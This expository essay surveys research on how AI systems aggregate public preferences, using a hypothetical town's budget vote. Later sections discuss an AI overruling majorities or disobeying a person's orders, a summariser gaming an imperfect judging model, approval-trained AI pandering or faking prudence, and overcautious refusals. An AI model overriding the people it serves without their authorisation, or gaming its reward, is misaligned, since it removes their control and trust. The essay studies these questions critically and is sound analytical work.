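Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 participants in a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE had the highest average score on all four datasets. For Bowling Green, it scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the best alternative scored 3.06. A language model assigned these scores, so the results do not show that the people themselves would feel better represented. On reviews of an obesity drug, PROSE scored 3.39 and a model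 that had read none of the reviews scored 3.15, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

### Minority views in model-written summaries

Many public consultations use a language model for the simpler purpose of summarising thousands of comments for officials. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 models on this task, using 3,000 written opinions on ten questions. The researchers also collected 4,500 human assessments of summaries and used them to train a separate model to judge how well a summary represents a given opinion.

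To study minorities more closely, they collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. A gap of 0.08 is equivalent to about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale the human assessors used.

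The researchers then used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, whatever their writers thought of them. Most models represented these less well too, by 0.03 on average for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap almost disappeared, so the smaller size of the minority groups did not explain the result. Fewer than one in ten of the opinions across the two minority sets belonged to both. People who felt isolated often expressed common views with little confidence, while people with rare views often did not know their views were rare.

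The evidence therefore consistently points to a bias, but the size of that bias is uncertain. The judging model's scores correlated with human assessors' scores at only about 0.48. Neither set of opinions corresponds to a political or ethnic minority, and the detailed study covered only two questions. Even a small loss matters if officials read only the summary, because they will not know what it left out.

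*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests adding fairness constraints to the models that write summaries, or training them with its judging model as the source of reward. With the second approach, a summariser could learn to score well with an imperfect judging model without representing people any better. The Habermas Machine instead lets people object to a draft, which increased the weight of minority views in groups of about five. Generative social choice reserves space for any group that is large enough and agrees on a statement. It doesn't reserve space for a view that only a few people hold, although a summary might still need to include that view if it contains a fact that everyone else has missed.

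Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help citizens understand each other and express their views, but should not be directly involved in formal decisions. They accept that models can group and summarise thousands of comments, provided the method preserves minority perspectives. This separation is hard to maintain in practice, because leaving an argument out of a summary can affect a decision as much as a vote can.

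### Decisions the organiser keeps

All these methods require someone to choose the participants and questions, set the length of a list or the score a rule must reach, and turn the answers into instructions for a model. Wherever the public has not settled these matters, the organiser acts as a trustee, even though the developer can look like a delegate because it appears to act on other people's judgment.

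This discretion is less worrying in Huang and colleagues' process than in OpenAI's. Huang and colleagues set their criteria for removing statements in advance and based their cut-off on the length of an existing document, without regard to which rules would pass. They could still have been wrong, but they had little opportunity to favour a particular result. OpenAI's reviewers considered proposals one at a time, knowing what each would change, so they could catch a dangerous rule but could also have rejected one that was merely inconvenient for the company.

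Suppose sixty of the town's residents propose the rule "always return spare money to households", and the organiser expects it to ruin the waterworks. The organiser could remove the proposal as irrelevant before anyone votes, or could hold the vote, then refuse to adopt the rule and publish the forecast as the reason. The assistant would behave the same way in either case, but only in the second would the residents know that the organiser had overruled them and be able to dispute the forecast.

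Huang and colleagues published their data, as did OpenAI, so outsiders can test whether another cut-off or way of counting would have produced different rules. They cannot, however, use the survey data to check the discussions inside OpenAI. As a further safeguard, Fish and colleagues propose that, in important cases, participants should vote on the machine's statements alongside ones that other participants wrote. The organisers would adopt the machine's list only if no participant's statement revealed a group large enough to deserve better representation. Holding such a vote on a constitution would require a second survey, and the organisers would have to accept that the public might reject their draft.

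## Protecting minorities from majority decisions

If the town's AI puts ten issues to separate majority votes, and the same sixty residents outvote the same forty each time, the forty lose all ten. If every resident were equally likely to be in each majority, everybody would win about six. The forty are a persistent minority, a group that loses most votes because the same people form the majority each time. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* that even a fixed bloc of 51 per cent would control every decision.

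Proportionality requires that a group's influence over outcomes match its share of the population. It would give the forty about four of the ten decisions, which spreads the wins more evenly but satisfies fewer votes overall. When the sixty win all ten decisions, residents get what they voted for 600 times in total. When the sixty win six and the forty win four, the total falls to 520 (60 × 6 plus 40 × 4).

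### What majority tyranny shows about delegates

Alexis de Tocqueville made the phrase "tyranny of the majority" famous in the 1830s, and people use it for two different complaints. In a community of 100, a minority of 40 may complain that they have no influence, because they pay the same taxes as everybody else but never decide anything, even the library's opening hours. Or they may complain that the majority is doing them a serious wrong, such as cutting off their water. A proportional rule gives the 40 influence, but it does little for three people whom the other 97 want to mistreat, because controlling 3 per cent of decisions doesn't stop the majority from using the other decisions against them. Rights against mistreatment would protect those three but could leave the 40 losing every ordinary vote.

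If an AI delegate follows a separate majority vote on each of ten decisions, a bloc of sixty residents can outvote the other forty every time. This counts against a delegate that treats each vote in isolation, because it keeps no record of who has already lost. It doesn't rule out delegates in general, because the residents could instead instruct the AI to share out the decisions, and it would then be following instructions when it gave the forty their way on four of the ten. A trustee doesn't automatically protect minorities either. One that maximised total welfare would side with the sixty on every decision where each of them stood to gain as much as each of the forty stood to lose, which could be all ten.

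A minority that loses a vote has not necessarily been wronged. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, observes that popularity would not make a discriminatory policy just. Minority support would not make it just either. If the forty wanted to bar newcomers from the town, proportionality would be a reason to let them decide some things, but not that.

### Sharing out the decisions

The mathematics of proportionality comes largely from committee elections, where 51 per cent of voters can fill every seat if they all approve the same candidates. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed a minimum standard. Suppose n voters choose k winners, and each voter may approve any number of candidates. The result provides justified representation if every group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate includes someone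 who approves a winner. With 100 residents and ten places, any ten residents who all approve the same candidate must include someone who approves a winner.

This standard is easy to meet. If the forty all approve the same ten candidates, a committee with nine of the majority's candidates and one of theirs would pass. Extended justified representation requires more for larger groups. If a group has at least ℓ × n/k members who agree on at least ℓ candidates, at least one member must approve at least ℓ winners. For the forty, ℓ is 4. Only one member has to reach that number, as in the guarantee behind generative social choice, but if the forty all approve the same candidates, every member approves at least four winners.

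The method of equal shares meets the stronger standard. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, developed it for cities that let residents vote on spending. Each voter receives an equal share of the budget. From the projects whose supporters can jointly afford them, the method picks the one that costs its supporters least per head. It splits the price evenly among those supporters, except that anyone who runs short pays whatever they have left. This repeats until no remaining project is affordable to its supporters. Peters and his co-authors note that many cities instead divide the money between districts in advance, which fails groups such as cyclists or parents, who live all over the city. Equal shares doesn't need a list of groups, because any residents who support the same projects can pool their money.

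Chandak and colleagues adapted the method to a series of decisions. In the town, each resident would start with one unit, and each of the ten decisions would cost ten units. To win a decision, the sixty would pay 1/6 of a unit each, and the forty would pay 1/4 each. The side with the lower payment per person wins, so the sixty would win the first six decisions and run out of units, and the forty would win the last four.

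The totals are proportional, but the order of decisions now matters a great deal. The payments stop if the waterworks comes up sixth but continue if it comes up seventh, so whoever sets the agenda could exploit the order. A method that the Swedish mathematician Phragmén devised in the 1890s spreads the wins more evenly. Each decision places one unit of "load" on its supporters, and the rule picks the option that keeps the heaviest load as low as possible. The sixty would lead by 3 to 2 after five decisions and 6 to 4 after ten. Unlike equal shares, this method does not require the AI to know in advance how many decisions there will be.

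Equal shares can also fail a minority completely. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, seventy voters agree on all ten decisions, while the other thirty agree on the first seven but each want something different on the last three. The seventy win the first seven decisions and spend all their money. The thirty still have all of theirs, but each remaining decision costs ten units, and no option has more than one supporter among them, who cannot pay that alone. Most methods of settling those decisions then follow the seventy, so the thirty win nothing. Phragmén's method would guarantee the thirty at least two decisions that one of them approves. The guarantee is their share of the voters times the share of decisions on which they agree (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), multiplied by the ten decisions and rounded down.

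A person with unusual views needs a different guarantee. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) discusses rules with "bounded dry spells", under which each voter gets an outcome they approve at regular intervals. But if all 100 residents wanted different things, one of them would have to wait until the hundredth decision. Missed votes complicate any running tally, and *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes AI stand-ins for absent voters.

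Counting how many decisions each group wins treats all decisions as equally important. The sixty could win the vote on the waterworks while the forty win four votes on flower beds. Some versions let voters state how much they value each option and split its cost among them accordingly, as in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026). But when supporters pay for what they get, some will hide their support. Suppose each resident has $1,000 and sixty of them want a $30,000 playground, which would cost them $500 each. Ten of the sixty also want a $10,000 bandstand, but after paying for the playground they have only $5,000 left between them. If those ten leave the playground off their ballots, the other fifty still buy it, at $600 each, and the ten can afford the bandstand.

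The rule for spending leftover money can also be abused. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that in real city elections equal shares allocates only 45 per cent of the budget on average. Organisers therefore add a second procedure to spend the rest. If that procedure funds the most popular projects, the majority could control much more than its share of the budget.

### Proportional scoring rules

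Some systems apply one fixed formula instead of keeping a tally. The town's AI might rank pipes for repair by weighting their age and the number of households they serve, and residents may disagree about the weights. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that settling such disagreements by averaging people's preferred weights gives a minority less than its share. Researchers had proposed this method for the moral choices of driverless cars.

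They represent each group's weights as an arrow and measure disagreement by the angle between the arrows. At 90 degrees, two groups disagree on half of all pairs of options, and at 180 degrees they disagree on every pair. The table applies their model to a 60–40 split. It also shows the angular mean, which minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows instead of averaging the numbers.

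| Angle between the groups | Disputes the forty win under the ordinary average | Disputes the forty win under the angular mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 37% | 40% |
| 150° | 26% | 40% |
| 179° | 1% | 40% |

Dishonest reports make averaging worse. At 90 degrees, the sixty could report an arrow tilted about 42 degrees from their true one, away from the forty's, and the average would then point exactly where the sixty want it. The forty could respond with a false report too, and the two groups may never settle on fixed reports. Feffer and colleagues found that whenever they do settle, the majority wins every dispute.

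*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the angular mean treats any number of groups proportionally in the long run, provided the options are equally likely to differ in every direction. Proportionality here means that each group agrees with the resulting rankings on a share of all pairs at least as large as its share of the collective. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts pairs that nobody disputes. Two groups at 90 degrees already agree on half the pairs, so ranking by the sixty's weights alone would meet a 40 per cent guarantee even though the forty would lose every dispute. In the two-group case, the angular mean does better than its guarantee, as the table shows.

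Baharav and colleagues also proved that no fixed formula of this kind can guarantee every group its share within each batch of options, although the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. Proportional Sequential Borda, a rule from *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025), avoids this problem by lowering people's weight after each choice they helped make.

In tests on data about driverless cars, kidney allocation and food donations, people's weights were so similar that the choice of rule hardly mattered. Differences appeared when the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, the worst-served of 404 participants then got 0.3 times their proportional share under the ordinary average, 3.3 times under the angular mean and 76 times under Proportional Sequential Borda. But one person's share is only 1/404, so getting 3.3 times that share means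 agreeing with less than 1 per cent of the rankings' pairwise choices. Proportionality therefore gives one person very little protection, but it becomes valuable for a group as large as the forty.

### Proportional answers from a chatbot

A chatbot could give each view a share of its conversations, but standard training does not do this reliably. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if slightly more than half of people prefer one of two answers, both RLHF without a penalty for drift and Nash learning choose that answer every time. The paper's alternative, population-proportional alignment, is designed to give each answer a probability close to the share of people who like it best.

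Pairwise comparisons do not directly show how many people rank an answer first. Kim and colleagues use each answer's worst head-to-head result as an upper limit on that share, because anyone who preferred the rival cannot have ranked the answer first. They divide each limit by the sum of all the limits to set how often the assistant gives each answer. For the town's budget assistant, the worst results were 60 per cent for answer A (the tax cut), 40 per cent for B (both sides) and zero for C (continued payments). The assistant would therefore give A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, which matches the residents' first choices exactly.

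The match is not always so good. If fifty residents ranked the answers A, B, C and fifty ranked them C, B, A, every answer's worst result would be 50 per cent, so the assistant would give each answer a third of the time, although nobody ranks B first. With M answers, no method that relies only on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share. The method does limit manipulation, since a group with 40 per cent of the population can never push its favourite above 70 per cent by lying about its rankings.

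Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing the majority winner, so Kim and colleagues added a setting that adjusts the balance between the two. They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of twenty films. At its most proportional setting, its choice beat a randomly chosen film in 60 per cent of comparisons, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF. But the worst-served group got about half its proportional share, whereas it got nothing under RLHF.

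This approach suits matters of taste. On a question of fact, if 5 per cent of people believed a false answer, the approach would give that answer 5 per cent of the time.

A developer could instead keep a small panel of reward models that represent different parts of the population. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, studied how to reduce many people's rankings to a few representative ones. If the town reduced 100 rankings to five, each would stand for twenty residents, and the forty could expect two. The paper defines three ways to make this precise:

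- **Positional proportionality:** If forty residents rank the waterworks first, at least two of the five rankings must do so, and likewise for the top two places, the top three and so on.
- **Pairwise proportionality:** If forty residents prefer the waterworks to the tax cut, at least two of the five rankings must put them in that order.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions:** If forty residents put the waterworks and the school in their top two places, in either order, at least two of the five rankings must do the same.

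Positional proportionality and proportionality for solid coalitions can each always be achieved, but pairwise proportionality is sometimes impossible. The paper's simplest counterexample has four voters, two output rankings and 24 options. A computer search with the same number of voters and rankings found no counterexample with seven options or fewer. When preferences are single-peaked, one set of rankings can meet all three standards.

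A fair panel can still produce unfair decisions. If three of the five reward models reflect the preferences of the sixty and two reflect those of the forty, and the panel decides by majority, the forty lose every vote 3 to 2.

### Helping the worst-off group

The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. He thought they would accept inequality only where it benefits the least advantaged. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea by training a language model to maximise the reward of whichever group it serves worst.

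Their software has to find the groups itself. It starts with a chosen number of reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps. It then trains the language model by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest reward and adjusting the language model in that group's favour.

The experiments show that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. When the two groups of users were equal in size, the model predicted one group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing. A chatbot trained on that unbalanced data beat the original model in 55 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF scored 57.5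 and 60 per cent respectively. GPT-4 both played the users and judged the answers, so the figures are weak evidence about real minorities. The method works best when one answer can please everybody. In a smaller test, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short positive review could satisfy both.

The town's budget has no such answer. Suppose, as before, that the tax cut is worth one unit of welfare to each of the sixty, continued payments are worth two to each of the forty, and neither group gains from the other's choice. A rule that maximises the worse-off group's expected welfare would choose the tax cut with a probability of two thirds, because each resident then expects two thirds of a unit. The forty would get their way half as often as the sixty, even though each of them has twice as much at stake. The result would be the same if the minority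 were four people instead of forty.

This also creates an incentive to lie. If the forty claimed that continued payments were worth only half a unit to them, the rule would continue the payments with probability two thirds. Feffer and colleagues warn that a related method, which minimises the largest regret of any group, may be open to similar misreporting.

The method also needs to compare welfare between groups, and reward scores are poorly suited to this. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding ten points to all of one group's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but could change which group counts as worst off. The number of groups matters too. If the software looks for two, it may place the household in debt among the sixty and fail to account for its different needs.

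Even the philosophical case for giving priority to the worst-off is open to dispute. Neuman notes that the economist John Harsanyi used the same thought experiment as Rawls but concluded that someone who had an equal chance of being anyone, and wanted the best result on average, would maximise average welfare. The case therefore depends on how much risk people would accept, and an AI's designer cannot learn that from a reward model.

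### Rights beyond the vote

Rights put some decisions beyond the reach of a majority vote. Rawls held that the gains of some people cannot simply make up for severe losses to others, and he ranked equal basic liberties first among his principles. Suppose the sixty have their own wells, and the town's charter bars any budget that would leave a household without safe running water. If the sixty vote to stop the waterworks payments, an AI that applies the charter would refuse to stop them. It would also refuse if the vote were 96 to 4, a case in which a proportional rule would give the four almost nothing.

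To apply this right, the AI needs a forecast, but it does not need to measure anyone's preferences or welfare. For example, stopping the payments might raise the chance of a failure within five years from 5 to 30 per cent. The AI must then block the cut if the charter sets a limit of 20 per cent, but allow it if the limit is 50 per cent. If the charter gave no figure, the AI would have to decide how much risk is too much, so it would be acting partly as a trustee even while applying a rule that the residents wrote.

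A list of rights protects people only from the losses it covers. In a town of 100, a minority of 40 could lose ten votes on parks, buses and library hours without the town violating any right. A list that is too broad lets individuals block the majority. If every resident had a right to a refund of unspent taxes, one person could overrule the other 99. Sen's liberal paradox shows that even narrow personal rights can block an outcome that everybody prefers.

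How well these rights protect a minority also depends on who can change them. If a simple majority can amend the charter, the sixty can repeal the right to water the day before the budget vote. If an amendment needs two thirds, repeal takes 67 residents, so the sixty cannot do it alone. The rules with the highest authority in OpenAI's Model Spec resemble such rights, except that the company wrote them and can amend them.

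### Letting the AI overrule a majority

A charter cannot anticipate every wrong, and it may miss harm that builds up through many small defeats. The town could therefore let the AI overrule any majority decision it judges seriously unjust to a minority. This takes more information than the other remedies, because the AI must estimate how each decision affects each group and distinguish an injustice from an ordinary defeat.

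Even a fairly accurate AI would often intervene wrongly, because most of the minority's defeats are not injustices. Suppose two of the ten majority decisions would seriously wrong the forty. If the AI recognises 80 per cent of real injustices and mistakes 20 per cent of ordinary defeats for injustices, it will on average block 1.6 of the two unjust decisions and 1.6 of the eight legitimate ones, so half of its interventions will be errors. If it acted only when a loss was severe and hard to reverse, it would block fewer legitimate decisions but miss more real injustices.

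Neuman explores a reason to trust a language model with such judgments. A model has no class, race or income of its own, and its training text contains the views of a wide variety of people, so it might be more impartial than any human judge. But Neuman also warns that the model may simply average the opinions in its training text or repeat the outlook of dominant institutions. Both possibilities are especially damaging here. An average gives the least weight to the smallest groups, which the AI is supposed to protect. Neuman adds that further training can make a model sound calm and conciliatory while it avoids deciding whose interests must yield.

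Discretion is also easy to abuse. The forty could learn to describe every defeat as an injustice, and if the AI accepted six of their ten complaints, they would control more decisions than the sixty. A company that maintains waterworks could supply the AI and have it treat any cut to maintenance as an injustice to someone. Residents can recalculate a proportional tally or compare a refusal with the wording of a charter, but they would find this kind of abuse hard to detect because a judgment of injustice gives them much less to check.

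### Whether an unelected guardian has standing

The sixty could object that nobody elected the AI to protect the forty, and that if it rejects what most residents want, it is ruling the town instead of representing it.

Part of this objection assumes that a good representative's decisions must match its constituents' opinions. Rehfeld replies that such a match is a poor test on its own. An AI that always followed the sixty would match majority opinion on ten issues out of ten and the forty's opinion on none, so the result depends on whose opinions count. A close match could also arise because the AI had persuaded residents to want what it already planned to do.

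Rehfeld's point implies that disagreeing with the majority does not in itself make the AI a bad representative, but it does not give the AI authority. A stranger with excellent judgment might also protect the forty, and would still have no right to set the town's budget.

The residents can supply that authority by voting for the protection in advance. If ninety of the 100 approve it, at least fifty of the sixty and thirty of the forty must have voted in favour, so most people on both sides support it. A vote of 60 to 40 would not show this, and neither would a default setting that the supplier chose. The approval also means more when residents know what they are approving. They can work out in advance what a proportional rule would do with any set of votes, but if they approve a general power to prevent injustice, they are accepting judgments that nobody has made yet. Without such approval,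 the AI could still publish its estimate of how the tax cut would affect the forty before residents vote on it, and leave the decision to them.

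## When independent judgment serves people better than their votes

Giving an AI the authority to overrule a town's votes can leave the town better or worse off, depending on how often the AI is right when the voters are wrong and whether it has any reason to act on its information.

### Obeying a person or inferring what they want

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the simplest case, in which one robot (meaning any autonomous system) serves one person. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot's reward is the person's reward, so it has no aims of its own. The person knows what they value, but the robot can learn about it only from the orders.

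The person in the model sometimes orders the wrong action. The chance that they order a particular action is proportional to e^(value/β), where "value" is how good the action really is for them. When β is close to zero, they almost always order the best action, and as β grows, their orders become random. Milli and colleagues compared a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the person's values from all the orders so far and takes the action it estimates is best. They call the second robot's average extra reward the autonomy advantage.

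Suppose a resident chooses each year between paying into a repair fund and taking the money in cash. She always wants the same option, but orders the wrong one 30 per cent of the time because she fills in the form in a hurry. A robot that obeys each order will do what she wants 70 per cent of the time, however many years it serves her. A robot that follows whichever option she has ordered more often will be right 78 per cent of the time after three orders and 92 per cent after eleven. Both robots act the same way on her first order, so the second does better only because it sometimes disobeys her in later years.

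Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the two are the same only if the person makes no mistakes. The best robot can always choose to obey, so having other options cannot make it do worse if it chooses correctly among them. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from the robot's independence, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want because each order is weaker evidence.

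### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

This assumes that the robot knows what kinds of things the person might care about. Suppose the resident orders cash in three years out of ten, each time because she has lost work and needs the money. A robot whose model leaves out her income will treat those orders as mistakes. It will override her in exactly those years and be right 70 per cent of the time, while an obedient robot would be right every time.

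Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the person might value. A robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. The extra features probably made it more obedient because each one gave it another way to explain an order that would otherwise look like a mistake.

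They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is too simple. The robot first obeys every order for a period, ten orders in the simulations, and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This check improved the robot's performance when its model was missing features and didn't reduce it when the model was correct.

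They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. The simulations support this, because leaving out something a person cares about does much more harm than including something irrelevant, and nobody can list everything a person cares about. The simulations don't test another reason for caution. The simulated people made random mistakes of the kind the robot expected, but real mistakes can be consistent. If someone always puts off paying for repairs, a robot that learns from orders alone would take the habit for a preference.

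A robot in this model cannot ask a question or make a counter-offer. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) simulates robots that can do both, and can also refuse with or without an explanation. Training methods designed for safety made the robots more robust, but also prone to excessive caution. People who rated possible replies to an unsafe order most trusted refusals that came with a safe alternative. The town's AI could respond to the request for a tax cut in the same way, by keeping up the waterworks payments and offering the household in debt a loan.

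### From one person to a population

A group of 100 residents gives no single order until an aggregation rule combines their votes, and it has no single set of values to infer. An AI built on the one-person model would look for one set of values behind all 100 votes and conclude that the forty residents who want to keep the payments had filled in the form wrongly. This repeats the missing-feature error, because the model leaves out who cast each vote. The AI could instead estimate each resident's values separately, but each resident gives only one order a year, in the budget vote. At the error rate in the earlier example, the AI would need eleven years to reach 92 per cent accuracy.

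The guarantee also means something different for a group. Beating obedience makes a person better off on average when the robot serves only them, but when it serves 100 people, it means a higher score on whatever combined measure the designer chose. If each of the forty has twice as much at stake as each of the sixty, as in the earlier example, an AI that inferred this correctly and maximised total welfare would continue the payments. The sixty would still be worse off than if it had obeyed, and the proof by Milli and colleagues gives them no reason to accept that.

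### The jury theorem

A population does have one advantage over a single person, which is that different people's mistakes can cancel out. Condorcet proved this in 1785, in the same book as his voting paradox. Suppose that n voters (an odd number) answer a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, that each is right with probability p, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with this probability:

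P = sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. As the number of voters grows, P approaches one if p is above one half and zero if p is below one half.

| Number of voters | Majority's accuracy if each is right 40% of the time | If each is right 55% of the time | If each is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
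| 1 | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 63% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 84% | 98% |

If 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority decision is wrong about once in fifty times, compared with once in ten for an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time. But the adviser does better if each voter is right only 55 per cent of the time, or if only eleven of the 101 vote. The effect of low turnout is one argument for tying an AI's authority to turnout.

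The adviser can also vote. If everyone's errors are independent, the most accurate rule weights each opinion by log(p/(1 − p)), so an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time gets as much weight as 5.4 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Adding the adviser's vote to the other 101 raises the group's accuracy from 98 to about 99 per cent. On these assumptions, the town's AI should readily defer to the residents. If they split 60 to 40 on whether the pipes will fail, and each is independently right 60 per cent of the time, the odds that the sixty are right are 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. A contrary forecast from the AI, at 90 per cent accuracy, gives odds of only 9 to 1 the other way.

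But the vote on the tax cut did not answer that question. The household in debt may believe the forecast and still vote for the money, so its vote is not evidence about the pipes. The theorem gives the AI a reason to ask residents what they expect to happen, separately from what they want, and to treat their answers as evidence. It does not show that a majority is right about how to weigh money now against water later, since that question may have no correct answer.

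### Errors that people or machines share

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the evidence is fairly clear on four questions out of five, and each resident is right 70 per cent of the time on those. On the fifth, everyone sees the same misleading evidence, and each resident is right only 20 per cent of the time. Residents are still right 60 per cent of the time on average. But the majority of 101 is right on nearly all of the clear questions and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy is about 80 per cent, and a million more voters would not improve it. The state of the pipes could easily be one of the misleading questions, because the water tastes fine until they burst.

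This changes what the AI should do when it disagrees with the vote. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time on either type of question and errs independently of the voters. If the voters also err independently of one another, the AI will be right in only about one in six of its disagreements with the majority, so overruling the vote will usually be a mistake. If the voters share errors, as in the example, the AI will be right in about two thirds of them. Neither the AI's accuracy nor the average voter's differs between the two cases. So a supplier who reports only that its system is more accurate than the typical resident has not shown that the system should overrule the residents' vote.

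The AI's errors need the same scrutiny. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time overall might be right on 98 per cent of familiar questions but only 58 per cent of unfamiliar ones, if a fifth of the questions are unfamiliar. If 500 towns use the same AI and it underestimates how long clay pipes last, every town with clay pipes will overspend at the same time, whereas majorities voting separately in each town would tend to make different mistakes. An AI can also do worse than chance on a whole class of questions, for instance when it drifts towards its default stance, the position a language model takes when it has no information about whom it represents.

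People who consult an AI before voting bring its errors into the vote. Suppose thirty of the 101 voters copy the answer of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, while the other 71 still judge independently. Each of the thirty becomes much more accurate, but the majority's accuracy drops from 98 per cent to about 90, because the thirty vote as a bloc and the others can seldom outvote them when the AI is wrong. A town that wants both an accurate AI and an informative vote should probably collect residents' own estimates before showing them the AI's.

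### Officials who want to keep their jobs

A representative who knows better than the voters may still do what they ask to keep the job. In 1950, amid public alarm about Communism, Governor Earl Warren of California was running for re-election and proposed a law requiring state employees to swear they were not Communists. Seven months earlier, he had denounced a similar oath for University of California staff. As Snyder (2011) recounts, the political economist Kenneth Shotts concluded from Warren's later writings that Warren knew the law was likely to be ineffective and contrary to the spirit of the First Amendment.

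Shotts calls it pandering when a leader chooses a policy that voters believe is best for them while knowing that another would serve them better. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Shotts published the standard model of pandering in 2001. In their model, an executive receives private information about which of two policies will work, and more competent executives receive more reliable information. Voters begin with a preference for one policy. They see which one the executive picks and may learn how it turned out before choosing between the executive and a challenger. The executive has good reason to follow the private information if voters are likely to learn the result before they vote, or if the race is so one-sided that the choice of policy cannot change who wins. The executive may pander if the race is close and voters are unlikely to learn the result in time.

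Later work by Scott Ashworth and Shotts shows why the unpopular choice is risky. In their model, as Snyder explains, voters re-elect an incumbent who chose the popular policy unless it proves wrong, but re-elect one who chose the unpopular policy only if it proves right. Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that the unpopular policy is right, and there is a 50 per cent chance that voters will find out which policy is right before the election. The unpopular policy then gives a 45 per cent chance of re-election (0.9 × 0.5), and the popular one gives 55 per cent. The official could choose the unpopular policy without hurting the chance of re-election only if voters had more than about a 56 per cent chance of finding out.

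Some incumbents err in the opposite direction and may choose an unpopular policy against the evidence in order to look like leaders. Canes-Wrone and her co-authors call this "fake leadership". Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, finds that it happens only if voters learn more about the results of one policy than of the other, for reasons unrelated to how much effort they put into finding out. The waterworks meet this condition. If the payments stop and the pipes burst, everyone will know, but if the payments continue and the pipes hold, nobody can tell whether they would have held anyway. An AI that wanted a reputation for prudence could keep paying for repairs that its own inspection records showed were unnecessary.

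These models closely fit AI systems trained on approval. Annotators in RLHF usually judge an answer as soon as they read it, long before anyone knows whether the advice was good. They therefore have almost no chance of learning the result in time, and the reward model measures only their approval. If the town trained its AI on residents' immediate reactions to each budget, the AI would probably propose the tax cut even if it could forecast the pipe failure perfectly. To benefit from the AI's knowledge, the town would have to delay the ratings until the results were in, or give the AI an objective other than approval.

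### Politicians and judges

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole ask who should decide: the public, a politician who must win re-election, or a "judge", meaning any official voters cannot remove. They start from the trustee view, quoting George Clymer, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, who held that a representative's task was "to think for and not with his constituents."

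Their model has two periods with one decision in each. The popular choice is right with probability p. An official always knows which choice is right for the public, but shares the public's aims with probability π and otherwise prefers the wrong choice. Officials value making the decision they prefer and staying in office. If voters learn nothing about the first decision before the election, the expected number of correct decisions out of two is as follows.

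| Who decides | Formula | p = 0.6, π = 0.8 | p = 0.9, π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 2p | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| A judge | 2π | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| A politician who cares most about staying in office | p + π | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| A politician who cares most about the decision | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.63 | 1.73 |

A politician who cares most about office makes the popular choice in the first period, regardless of what she knows. In the second period she faces no further election and does as she likes. Her result always falls between the public's and the judge's, so one of those two does at least as well as she does. A politician who cares most about the decision follows her own preference from the start. She does slightly better than the judge because voters can learn from her first choice and replace her if it suggests that she does not share their aims.

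The results improve if voters might learn before the election whether the first decision was right. Let δ be the value an official puts on a second term, relative to making the decision she prefers now, and let q be the chance that voters learn this. When δ × q exceeds 1, there is an equilibrium in which every official makes the right choice in the first period, even those who would rather not. The expected number of correct decisions is then 1 + π, or 1.80 in the example. Fast feedback therefore lets the public use an official's knowledge without trusting her aims.

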